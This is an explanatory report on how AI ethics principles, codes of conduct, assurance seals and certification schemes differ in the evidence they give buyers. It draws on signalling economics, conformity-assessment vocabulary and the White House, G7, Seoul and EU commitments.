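# Codes of conduct, assurance seals and certification schemes for AI: what each shows and on what evidence

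## What it takes to show that an AI system can be trusted

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) have several voluntary ways to show that their systems deserve trust. They can publish ethics principles, which state values such as fairness or transparency, or sign codes of conduct, which list the behaviours they promise. They can obtain certificates, in which an independent body states that an organisation, product or person meets the requirements of a named standard or scheme. They can also display assurance seals, which are marks for buyers and users that may rest on anything from the company's own declaration to a full audit.

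AI assurance is the work behind such instruments: measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated criteria. The idea comes from accounting, where an independent auditor examines a company's figures so that outsiders can rely on them. The British government wants a similar market for AI. Its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) set out a plan in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took this up in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which a ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), announced in September 2025. In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) argued in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that those who release AI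 systems should have to prove they perform as claimed. It thought voluntary certification could help buyers choose, provided it was rigorous and independent enough.

CDEI separates trustworthiness, meaning whether something deserves trust, from trust, which is what people feel or do. When the two don't match, people who rely on a bad system run risks they did not expect, and people who refuse a good one lose its benefits. Matching them requires solving an information problem (finding out, reliably and consistently, whether the system is any good) and a communication problem (getting the evidence to people in a form they can use). A seal on a website may solve only the communication problem, since everyone understands it but perhaps nobody measured anything. A long technical test report may contain good evidence in a form that people can't use.

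*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses a definition from the philosopher Karen Jones, under which a party is trustworthy in some domain if it is competent there and would treat the fact that someone is counting on it as a compelling reason to do what they expect. Tests can provide evidence of a supplier's competence, but it is much harder to judge in advance how the supplier will act once a customer depends on it. This is one reason some instruments examine the company and not the software.

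### The buyer's problem

The British trade association techUK points out in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that most organisations buy AI rather than build it. In an invented example, a company called Brackenfold sells software that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain is thinking of buying it. The chain wants to know whether the ranking picks out people who would do the job well, whether it treats men and women alike, and whether both will still be true after the next update. Brackenfold's engineers know a good deal about this, including which tests they ran and did not publish. The chain has only a demonstration and a brochure. Even after buying the software, it will learn slowly, because it will never find out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

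Economists call this information asymmetry, and Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that it can prevent trade entirely. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), explaining that year's Nobel prize in economics, considered the paper probably the most important single work on the economics of information. Akerlof's example is a used-car market. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car of quality *x* at *x*, and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car should change hands. But only the owners know *x*. At a price *p*, they sell only cars worth *p* or less to them, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at 1.5 × *p*/2, or three quarters of the price. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them. No trade takes place at any price, although every owner could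 have found a willing buyer if buyers could see quality.

The loss from dishonest selling thus includes the honest business it prevents as well as what cheated buyers overpay. Akerlof listed some institutions that counter this problem: guarantees, which move the risk to the seller; brand names, which let a disappointed customer retaliate by buying elsewhere; and licences and diplomas, which attest to skill.

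Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) apply the model to AI in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*. They write for the Digital Trust Council and want more certification, so they are not neutral, but their argument is reasonable. A company that pays for safety teams and outside testing looks to buyers much like one that only writes about them, so buyers discount both. Being open is a poor solution for a firm acting alone. If Brackenfold publishes its tool's weaknesses, competitors and lawyers can use them against it, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids that risk. The paper also cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. This is evidence that investors cannot tell suppliers apart, but it does not show that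 they mark down the good ones.

Real users may discount too little. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes a small artificial market with 330 participants. Each person made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, and could delegate any of them to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, the "lemons", 15%. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. When three of the ten systems were lemons, participants delegated about 60% of their decisions. When nine were lemons, they still delegated about a third, although a system picked at random would then have been right less than a quarter of the time. They learned a little over the rounds and then stopped learning. In Akerlof's model buyers leave a bad market, but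 these participants often stayed and got bad advice.

### When a mark carries information

A vendor can try to stand out by acquiring something that buyers can see. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when this succeeds, using the example of employers who can observe education but not ability. The signal must cost able people less than it costs others. In his numerical example, workers in one group produce 1 and workers in the other produce 2, and education *y* costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2. An employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive don't enrol if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, and the more productive do if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when *y\** is between 1 and 2. Below that range everybody enrols and above it nobody does, so employers can't use education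 to distinguish the groups.

Education does not make anyone more productive in this example, and a certificate could likewise be informative without improving any product. Any bar between 1 and 2 separates the groups equally well, so raising it within that range places a greater burden on the good workers without giving the employer any more information.

A requirement is evidence that an AI supplier can be trusted only if it is harder for an untrustworthy supplier to meet. Signing a code of conduct takes any supplier an afternoon with a lawyer, and an audit fee is the same for everyone, so neither helps tell suppliers apart. An auditor's request for two years of test records does help, because a company that kept them can meet it far more easily than one that did not.

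Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into numbers. Let *p* be the share of suppliers that the buyer takes to be sound before seeing any mark, *a* the share of sound suppliers that hold the mark, and *b* the share of unsound suppliers that hold it. Then:

P(sound, given the mark) = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

The figures in this example are invented. The supermarket chain believes that 40 of every 100 vendors of CV-screening tools are sound. If 90% of the sound vendors and 80% of the unsound ones sign a code, 36 of the 84 signatories are sound, or about 43%. If 95% of the sound vendors and 30% of the unsound ones pass an audit, 38 of the 56 certificate holders are sound, or about 68%.

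| Mark (invented figures) | Sound vendors that hold it | Unsound vendors that hold it | Chance that a holder is sound | Chance that a non-holder is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed code | 90% | 80% | 43% | 25% |
| Audit certificate | 95% | 30% | 68% | 5% |
| A mark everyone gets | 100% | 100% | 40% | no such vendor |

The signature hardly changes the estimated chance that a system is sound, and a mark that everyone gets does not change it at all. The certificate raises it much more, though nearly a third of certified systems are still unsound.

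The last column assumes that every vendor applies for the audit. If only one in five sound vendors and one in five unsound vendors apply, a certificate still raises the estimate to 68%, but a missing certificate lowers it only from 40% to about 36%, because most sound vendors never applied. A buyer can therefore learn almost nothing from a missing certificate when few companies have joined a voluntary scheme.

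Suppliers can also choose the assurance services that flatter them, a practice CDEI warned of as "ethics washing". If every vendor in the invented market can try up to three auditors, with independent results, and show only a pass, an unsound vendor's chance of getting a certificate rises from 30% to about 66%. The value of a certificate to the buyer falls from 68% to about 50%, even though the auditors are as careful as before.

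Prior beliefs also matter. In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, some participants saw an accuracy label for each system. All the good systems and a third of the bad ones, the lemons, had high scores. By Bayes' rule, a high-scoring system is good with a probability of 88% when three of the ten are lemons, 67% when six are, and 25% when nine are. Participants who saw the label delegated no more often than before but chose better systems. They earned 36 more coins per task with three lemons and 24 more with six, out of a possible 300. With nine lemons the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance. A label that helps buyers in a decent market may therefore do little when nearly all the systems are bad, even though buyers need it most then.

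Spence's employers had one more advantage over the supermarket chain: some time after hiring, they found out what their workers could do and corrected their beliefs about diplomas. Buyers of AI often lack that feedback or have to pay for it. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models this as a repeated game in which users decide whether to keep monitoring and developers decide whether to build safe systems. When monitoring is cheap and punishment is meaningful, developers build safe systems and people use them widely. When monitoring is costly or punishment is weak, developers tend to move towards unsafe systems, and users either give up on AI or, worse, keep using it. This result comes from a model, not market data, but it suggests that a certificate, which makes checking cheaper, needs to be backed by some penalty.

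### Six links from promise to proof

The standards bodies ISO and IEC set out the international vocabulary for this field in *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020). Conformity assessment means showing that an object meets specified requirements. The object can be almost anything, including a product, service, person, organisation or claim. The rules for doing this in a particular area make up a scheme, and the body that writes and maintains them is the scheme owner.

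Any instrument for showing trustworthiness, from a page of principles to a full certificate, has up to six links. The right-hand column below shows a strong version for the fictional Brackenfold.

| Link | Question for the buyer | ISO/IEC 17000 terms | Brackenfold (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | What does the supplier assert, and about what? | Object | The ranking tool treats men and women alike |
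| Criteria | What would count as meeting the claim? | Specified requirements | A maximum gap between the shares of men and women that the tool puts forward |
| Evidence | What did anyone look at? | Testing, inspection, audit | A test on 5,000 past applications |
| Assessor | Who judged the evidence? | First, second or third party | An independent certification body |
| Mark | What does the buyer see, and what does it cover? | Attestation, scope | A certificate for version 4, for shop-floor jobs |
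| Upkeep | What happens when things change? | Surveillance, suspension, withdrawal | A yearly check, and a new test for each new model |

CDEI borrows a similar list from accountancy: a relationship between three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. The list has no element for upkeep. Accounts may not need one because they cover a year that is over, but software needs one if its maker updates it every few weeks.

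ISO/IEC allow requirements to be detailed or general. A company can meet a general one, such as "The supplier shall consider fairness", by holding a meeting. The ISO/IEC vocabulary also distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Brackenfold's test on old applications can verify a result. The claim that the tool will behave the same way with next year's applicants can only be validated, which is weaker support because it shows that the claim is plausible, not that it is true.

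Attestation is a formal statement that an object, such as an AI system, has been shown to meet specified requirements. Its scope is the objects or characteristics it covers, so a certificate for version 4 of a system does not cover version 5. ISO/IEC notes that an attestation does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee. Surveillance means repeating the assessment to keep the statement valid. The issuing body can suspend the statement temporarily or withdraw it permanently, either because the object no longer meets the requirements or at the client's request.

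### What can serve as evidence

CDEI arranged AI assurance techniques along a spectrum by how exactly their subject can be measured. Impact assessments, which try to foresee a system's effects on people before it goes into use, are at the uncertain end. Canada's government requires its departments to complete one, which at the time had 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation. An impact evaluation looks for the same effects after the system is in use. A risk assessment, in CDEI's usage, covers risks to the business, such as damage to its reputation, so it may miss harm to job applicants that never becomes public.

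Nearer the middle, a bias audit examines a system's inputs and outputs for unfair differences, and a compliance audit checks a company against internal rules, outside regulations or the law. Performance testing compares results with numerical targets fixed in advance. Formal verification, at the exact end, is a mathematical proof that software has some property. Brackenfold might be able to prove that its program never reads the date-of-birth field, but not that its rankings are fair, because fairness has no single definition to put into the proof. CDEI states that formal verification cannot guarantee fair outputs.

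CDEI's list of techniques also includes certification and conformity assessment, which is a little confusing because, in ISO/IEC's vocabulary, testing is one of the activities within conformity assessment and a certificate is a statement that comes at the end. A buyer who hears that a product "has certification" still has to ask which of the other techniques were used.

The word "audit" covers just as wide a range. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for the companies with the most advanced models, defines four levels of assurance. The lowest is a review of one system over a few weeks, in which the auditors query the model much as a customer's software would and receive a limited amount of non-public information. The second takes months and adds samples of training and testing logs. The third lasts several years and gives auditors access to the model's internals and authority to investigate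 any area of concern. The highest is continuous verification designed to catch a company actively trying to deceive. Auditors at any of these levels could report that they found no serious problem, but their grounds for confidence would be very different.

### Who does the assessing

Under the ISO/IEC definition, the supplier carries out a first-party assessment itself or hires a consultant to do it on its behalf and under its control. Brackenfold's engineers have the best access to the tool and the strongest interest in a good result. A second party has a user's interest in the object being assessed. Examples are the supermarket chain and a purchasing agency that acts for it. ISO/IEC also count consumer organisations and regulators who protect consumers as second parties, although readers may think of regulators as independent. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest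 as a user.

A first party's statement of its assessment results is called a declaration, and a third party's is called a certification. Statements by second parties, such as customers, have no specific name. Large customers often keep their findings private, so small buyers gain little from them.

CDEI concluded that first- and second-party assurance will often be too weak to justify trust because the business interests of those involved interfere. An outside assessor does not remove that problem entirely, since the supplier normally picks and pays the assessor. One answer is accreditation, a formal check that a certification body is competent and impartial. Susanne Kuch and Raoul Kirmes, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, write in *AI Certification* that under ISO/IEC 17000 only accredited third parties may certify. But the standard's definition of certification requires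 third-party attestation, not accreditation, so a buyer who sees the word "certified" should not assume that anyone has checked the certifier.

### An organisation, a system or a person

The Certification Working Group is an international group of experts from universities, companies and non-profits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) lists organisations, their personnel, their systems and their products among the things that a body can certify. Buyers can easily overlook the difference between a certified company and a certified tool, though it is often decisive.

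Certifying a system would answer the supermarket chain's questions most directly. Kuch and Kirmes think the procedures exist: an assessor can inspect or test the data, the model, the software and the hardware, and combine the findings in a product certificate. But they find that agreed measures are missing. There is no accepted threshold for how much bias in a dataset is tolerable, or for when a model counts as robust, so two certification bodies could examine Brackenfold's tool competently and reach opposite verdicts. The Certification Working Group argued that purchasers cannot compare certificates unless governments first say what certification is supposed to achieve. This may partly be a matter of time. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), which drew on interviews with experts from fields such as aerospace, medical devices and cybersecurity,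 found that certification was consistently among the last parts of governance to mature, since it needs standards to certify against.

"System" can be defined narrowly or broadly. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who also compare ten existing instruments, complain that most evaluation stops at outputs, such as benchmark scores, and does not measure outcomes, meaning what happens to people once the system is in use. For example, Brackenfold's model could rank men and women evenly in a laboratory while shop managers using its list invite mostly men.

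Certifying an organisation means examining its management system: its policies, roles, risk assessments, records and reviews. This is only indirect evidence about any one product. Kuch and Kirmes nevertheless call it the only "trust anchor" available for complex models such as deep neural networks, whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. That seems too strong, because assessors can still test such models on the relevant task with whatever measures they have. But the reasoning behind it is sound. A well-run company watches how people use its tool, limits what goes into it and notices when the results go wrong, and a test on a single day covers none of that. The supermarket chain would want both kinds of evidence, since a management certificate alone would not give it a figure for how Brackenfold's tool treats women.

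Certificates for people attest to the knowledge and skill of an individual, such as an engineer or auditor. CDEI suggested them mainly as a way for assurance professionals to show that they know their trade. If the person who tested Brackenfold's tool holds one, the chain has some reason to take the test report seriously, but it still has to read the report.

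## Ethics principles: statements of values

A set of ethics principles supplies a claim, the first of the six links from promise to proof, but usually none of the other five. A typical set has a handful of headings, such as fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability, with a few sentences under each about what people who build or use AI should do. Most sets include no measure of fairness, name no one to check it and set no penalty for falling short.

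A company gives up little by publishing a statement of ethics principles. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, pointed out that developers who sign up to codes without clear, enforceable obligations give up nothing and can gain in reputation immediately. They risk that reputation if they misbehave, but he thought this a weak restraint because it works only while the public is watching.

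### Three sets compared

In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. Its five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency; safety and security; and accountability. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but they express a political commitment by the governments that adhere to them. A company that says it follows the OECD principles is therefore making its own promise and has not joined a scheme.

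UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. It is much longer, with four values, ten principles and a programme of policies. It too is addressed to governments, although it offers guidance to companies. Google's *AI Principles*, a current corporate set, have three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, recorded this wording in September 2026.

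One way to compare the three is by the evidence needed to show that a company or government has broken a principle.

| Source | Wording | What would show a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | "respect the rule of law, human rights, democratic and human-centred values" | Nothing definite, until someone defines values such as fairness |
| OECD | Information to "enable those adversely affected by an AI system to challenge its output" | A rejected job applicant asks for reasons and gets nothing usable |
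| UNESCO | "all reasonable efforts" to avoid discriminatory or biased results | A record of the efforts made, plus agreement on what was reasonable |
| UNESCO | No use of AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance" | A city that scores its residents |
| Google | "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" | Perhaps only a complete lack of oversight |

Words like "appropriate" and "reasonable" leave the company to decide how much is enough, though they are understandable in a text that has to cover both CV-ranking software and surgical robots. If Brackenfold, the fictional maker of a CV-ranking tool, had one employee look over the rankings once a month, it could call that appropriate human oversight, and nothing in the wording would prove it wrong. The UNESCO ban on social scoring is different because it names a practice that people can observe.

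Google reports on how it applies its principles. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) introduces the latest account, and Google (2026) describes a governance system that combines human expertise, user feedback and automated tools. This is first-party evidence, and Google chooses what to report.

### Shared words, different meanings

Hundreds of organisations have published AI ethics principles, and researchers have compared them to see whether they agree. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) gathered documents from four web pages that list such guidelines, from up to 200 Google results for each of six search phrases, and from the references in the documents they had already found. This produced 84 documents, including 19 from companies and 18 from government agencies. One researcher tagged the relevant passages, and two then grouped the tags into 11 principles.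 No principle appeared in every document, but transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, collected 200 documents from 37 countries, starting with two public inventories and adding others found through web searches. The team divided the reading and coding, and one person then reviewed all the coding. They sorted the principles into 17 groups. The most common were much the same as before, plus reliability and safety, which 78% of the documents mentioned. Guidelines without legal force made up 98% of the sample, and only 2% of the documents offered practical tools, such as self-assessment surveys or methods for reducing bias in a model.

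The larger survey is only partly an independent confirmation of the smaller one. Some documents, such as the guidelines of the software companies Tieto and Sage, are in both samples, and nearly two thirds of the larger survey's 200 documents date from 2017 to 2019, a period the smaller survey had largely covered.

Part of the agreement also comes from how the researchers counted. Jobin and colleagues grouped many ideas under justice and fairness, including equality, diversity, accessibility and redress. A document calling for a diverse workforce and one calling for a right of appeal therefore both count as support for the same principle. Corrêa and colleagues put diversity and accessibility in a separate group, so fairness covers different things in the two surveys.

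Both teams saw this problem and also examined what the principles mean. In Corrêa and colleagues' sample, one policy paper links fairness to AI that provides social and economic opportunities for all, while a set of principles from New Zealand defines it as AI that does not unjustly harm people. Brackenfold could meet the second definition by treating applicants evenly and still fail the first, because its tool creates no opportunities. Most documents hold developers accountable for an AI system, but some extend accountability to users and even to algorithms. Jobin and colleagues found that transparency could mean disclosing source code, the use of data, a system's limitations or investments in AI. They also found recommendations that conflict in practice. Collecting larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias, but it is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data.

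*Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles*, a study from August 2026, notes that the number and content of AI ethics principles still vary by country, think tank and company.

### Does a code change what developers decide?

Vague principles might still guide a company's staff. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and asked them to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was built on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full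 text.

Everyone then answered 11 short dilemmas, many of them based on questions programmers had posted online. In one, the developer could either download data to a personal hard drive to continue working at home or stay late at the office. Participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any of the 11 dilemmas, either among students or among professionals.

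This doesn't quite show that codes have no effect. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what a detailed code adds to a vague statement of values. The groups were also small, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. On one dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, against 50% of those who did not, and even this gap was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The study also recorded only what people said they would do. In a real job, there are more than two options, and a manager may be pressing for one of them.

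A side result hints that a memorable case may influence people more than a list of rules. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software cut a car's pollution only when it detected a test. None of them said they would write test-evading software, and the other students were significantly more willing to. But students weren't assigned to learn about the scandal, so the ones who follow the news may simply be more careful.

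Earlier experiments outside software had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010) that may explain the difference. In that analysis, the existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but codes had an effect where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

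### Why principles work better in medicine

Many AI principles resemble the four that doctors learn: respect people's autonomy, avoid harm, do good and be just. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) describes how medical ethics applies these to a decision about a patient. Specification means spelling out what a principle requires in a particular kind of case, and balancing means weighing principles that conflict.

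Mittelstadt argued that principles work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. Brackenfold's engineers answer to the company and its shareholders, and the rejected job applicant is not a customer. Medicine has also had centuries to work out what good conduct is, often after terrible failures. Nazi experiments on humans led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States helped bring about the Belmont Report of 1978. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never learn how their decisions affected anyone.

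Medicine has ethics committees, licensing boards and earlier cases to help turn principles into everyday rules. Methods for building values into software exist, but Mittelstadt found that they were used mostly in universities, where there is less pressure to ship a product. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, whereas a member expelled from the ACM can go on programming.

He also pointed out that fairness and dignity are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts, meaning that people with different political and moral views can reasonably disagree about how to define them. They can't resolve this by consulting a dictionary, and if they agree only on the words, they will still face the disagreement when they have to build something.

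Mittelstadt compares AI development with medicine but does not measure what principles have done inside AI companies. The comparison may also make medicine seem more ethical in practice than it is, though he concedes that hospitals face financial pressure and that medical codes have not prevented all misconduct. He still sees some use in principles, but he wanted companies to add independent ethical audits and clear lines of accountability, and governments to consider licensing the developers of high-risk systems. According to *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024), scandals that followed the publication of well-marketed guidelines also convinced many AI ethicists that high-level principles were at best insufficient.

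### The charge of ethics washing

Some critics accuse companies of ethics washing, which here means publishing principles to look responsible and keep regulators away. Mittelstadt found the charge hard to dismiss, because the documents offered few specific recommendations and gave policymakers a reason not to pass new laws. The principles also seldom provided for outside checks. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), Thilo Hagendorff compared just over 20 prominent guidelines and found that only four mentioned certification for AI products.

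This is evidence that the documents are weak, but not that the motives behind them are bad. Corrêa and colleagues are suspicious of the industry's haste to write its own rules, but allow that many of the promises may be genuine. A buyer doesn't need to decide whether they are. A cynical company can publish the same page just as easily as a sincere one, so by Spence's reasoning the page is weak evidence of sincerity.

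### From a value to a measurement

Defenders of principles can reply that someone has to name the values before anyone can write a test for them. *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace*, for example, describes the design of a workplace health and safety scorecard that draws on Australia's eight national AI ethics principles. CertifAIEd, a certification programme run by the engineers' association IEEE, also turns principles into criteria that an assessor can apply.

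Mittelstadt accepts that principles can be a starting point, but he adds that agreement on a principle does not carry over to the criteria derived from it. Each step needs its own justification. An invented test of Brackenfold's tool shows why. The value is fairness, and the company specifies it as treating men and women alike. It then needs a criterion, and there are at least two plausible ones:

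- The tool puts forward similar shares of all male and all female applicants.
- The tool puts forward similar shares of the qualified men and the qualified women.

In both cases, suppose "similar" means within five percentage points. Brackenfold runs the tool on 5,000 past applications, which experienced recruiters have already sorted into qualified and unqualified.

| Invented figures | Men | Women | Gap |
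|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 3,000 | 2,000 | |
| Put forward by the tool | 900 (30%) | 560 (28%) | 2 points |
| Qualified, according to the recruiters | 960 (32%) | 800 (40%) | |
| Qualified and put forward | 768 (80% of the qualified) | 520 (65% of the qualified) | 15 points |

The tool meets the first criterion but fails the second. Even a tool that picked out exactly the qualified applicants would meet only the second, because it would put forward 32% of the men and 40% of the women. More testing cannot show which criterion is right, because that depends on what the company, its customers and the applicants think fairness requires. If Brackenfold chooses a criterion after seeing the results, it can truthfully advertise the gap of two points and leave out the gap of fifteen. The criterion is much more useful to a buyer if the company had to choose it before seeing the results.

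The measurement can also be wrong. With this many applications, the margin of error on the 15-point gap is about four points either way. With only 50 qualified men and 50 qualified women, it would be about 17 points, so the same gap could be due to chance. The second criterion also depends on the recruiters' judgement. If they underrated women, many good female applicants were marked unqualified, and a tool that rejects them too can still meet the criterion.

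## Codes of conduct and company commitments

Brackenfold might state in its principles that its CV-ranking tool is fair. Under a code of conduct, it might instead commit to testing every new version on past applications and publishing the results within 30 days. Customers can see whether it published the results, so the company gives up some freedom by signing, though how much depends on what happens afterwards.

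### From drafting to breach

A government, a trade association, a panel of experts or a company itself writes the code and decides how much discretion the wording leaves companies. Companies then sign it for all or only some of their products. After that, each company should report what it has done, somebody should check the report, and a broken promise should have consequences. Four codes for developers of advanced AI differ most in these later steps.

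| | White House commitments (2023) | G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU code (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted it | US government | G7 governments | British and South Korean governments | Independent experts |
| Who takes part | 16 companies | Any eligible company that sends in a report | 16 companies at first, later more | 21 companies, plus xAI for one chapter |
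| Who reports | Companies, on some points | Companies, every year | Companies, on their approach to safety | Companies, to the EU's AI Office |
| Who checks | Nobody | Companies vouch for their own answers | Nobody | The AI Office |
| What follows a breach | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | Questions from the AI Office, with a law behind them |

### Three codes without an inspector

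Seven companies made eight promises to the White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out what they promised:

- to attack their own models in search of flaws, which the industry calls red-teaming;
- to share information about risks with governments and each other;
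- to protect model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model;
- to reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
- to mark AI-made sound and images;
- to publish what their models can and cannot do;
- to study risks to society;
- to apply AI to problems such as climate change.

The July text applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. Read literally, it did not cover a company's new model if that model only matched the industry's best. The September text applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best. The White House created no mechanism to monitor compliance. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulation covered the same issues, and the commitments remained in place after the next administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

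The G7 wrote its Hiroshima code in 2023 and then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor it. Companies answer a questionnaire built around the code's 11 actions, on subjects such as risk assessment and incident reporting, rather than signing the code as they did the White House one. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires them to attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge and to repeat the exercise at least every 12 months.

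The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, and its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* now lists 25 from the initial round. The OECD (2026) launched a new version in May that is meant to attract smaller companies as well. The common format makes companies easier to compare, but the answers are still first-party declarations. The OECD warns that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

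The Seoul commitments date from a summit in May 2024. The first 16 signatories included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates, and the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others had joined by February 2025. The boldest promise, in the UK Government's summary, was not to develop or deploy a model at all "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated", so its strength depends largely on how "sufficiently" is interpreted.

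Signatories also promised to be open about how they manage risk, chiefly by publishing a safety framework. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 12 companies with such frameworks, so at least four of the original 16 had none by early 2026. At the previous summit, in November 2023, four developers had agreed to let the British government test models before release, but three had not yet done so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

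### The EU code and the law behind it

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Following the EU's code of practice for these models is one way for providers to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts drafted the code and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright concern every provider, while the one on safety and security concerns only the few whose models are advanced enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk.

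Its promises are much more specific than those of the other three codes. The following examples come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide on a website about the law:

- **Transparency.** The provider fills in a standard form about the model, including its training data and energy use, and keeps it for at least ten years. A company that builds on the model can ask for the information and should normally get it within 14 days. Brackenfold could use this right if it had built its tool on a signatory's model.
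- **Copyright.** When the provider collects training data from the web, it does not get around paywalls, and it obeys the machine-readable signals with which website owners refuse copying.
- **Safety and security.** Before release, the provider defines levels of risk and justifies which of them it will accept, leaving a margin for error. It tests the model, goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable and sends the AI Office a report. It reports serious incidents to a deadline, which is two days if they affect critical infrastructure.

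A provider chooses which risks it will accept, as under the Seoul commitments, but it has to write down the reasons. The AI Office receives the full text within five working days of its completion.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) is detailed but still needs interpretation. One commitment requires providers to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than a year after the code, analyses what this commitment means. It distinguishes risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and offers a checklist because this measure most needed clarifying.

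The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later it sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But its capacity is limited. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

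Signing the code invites the AI Office to check whether a company follows it, so signing carries more risk for a company that does not intend to. A company that does not sign has to show compliance in some other way and can expect more questions. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also states that the AI Office will not necessarily treat it as a breach if a new signatory has not yet put everything into practice. Any signatory may withdraw at any time, though the law continues to apply to it.

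Euronews reported 26 early signatories in August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). An earlier version of the European Commission's list had 28, and the current one has 21. One name is new, and eight no longer appear, all little known, such as Accexible and Lawise. These eight may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed them, perhaps because only present or future providers of general-purpose models can sign.

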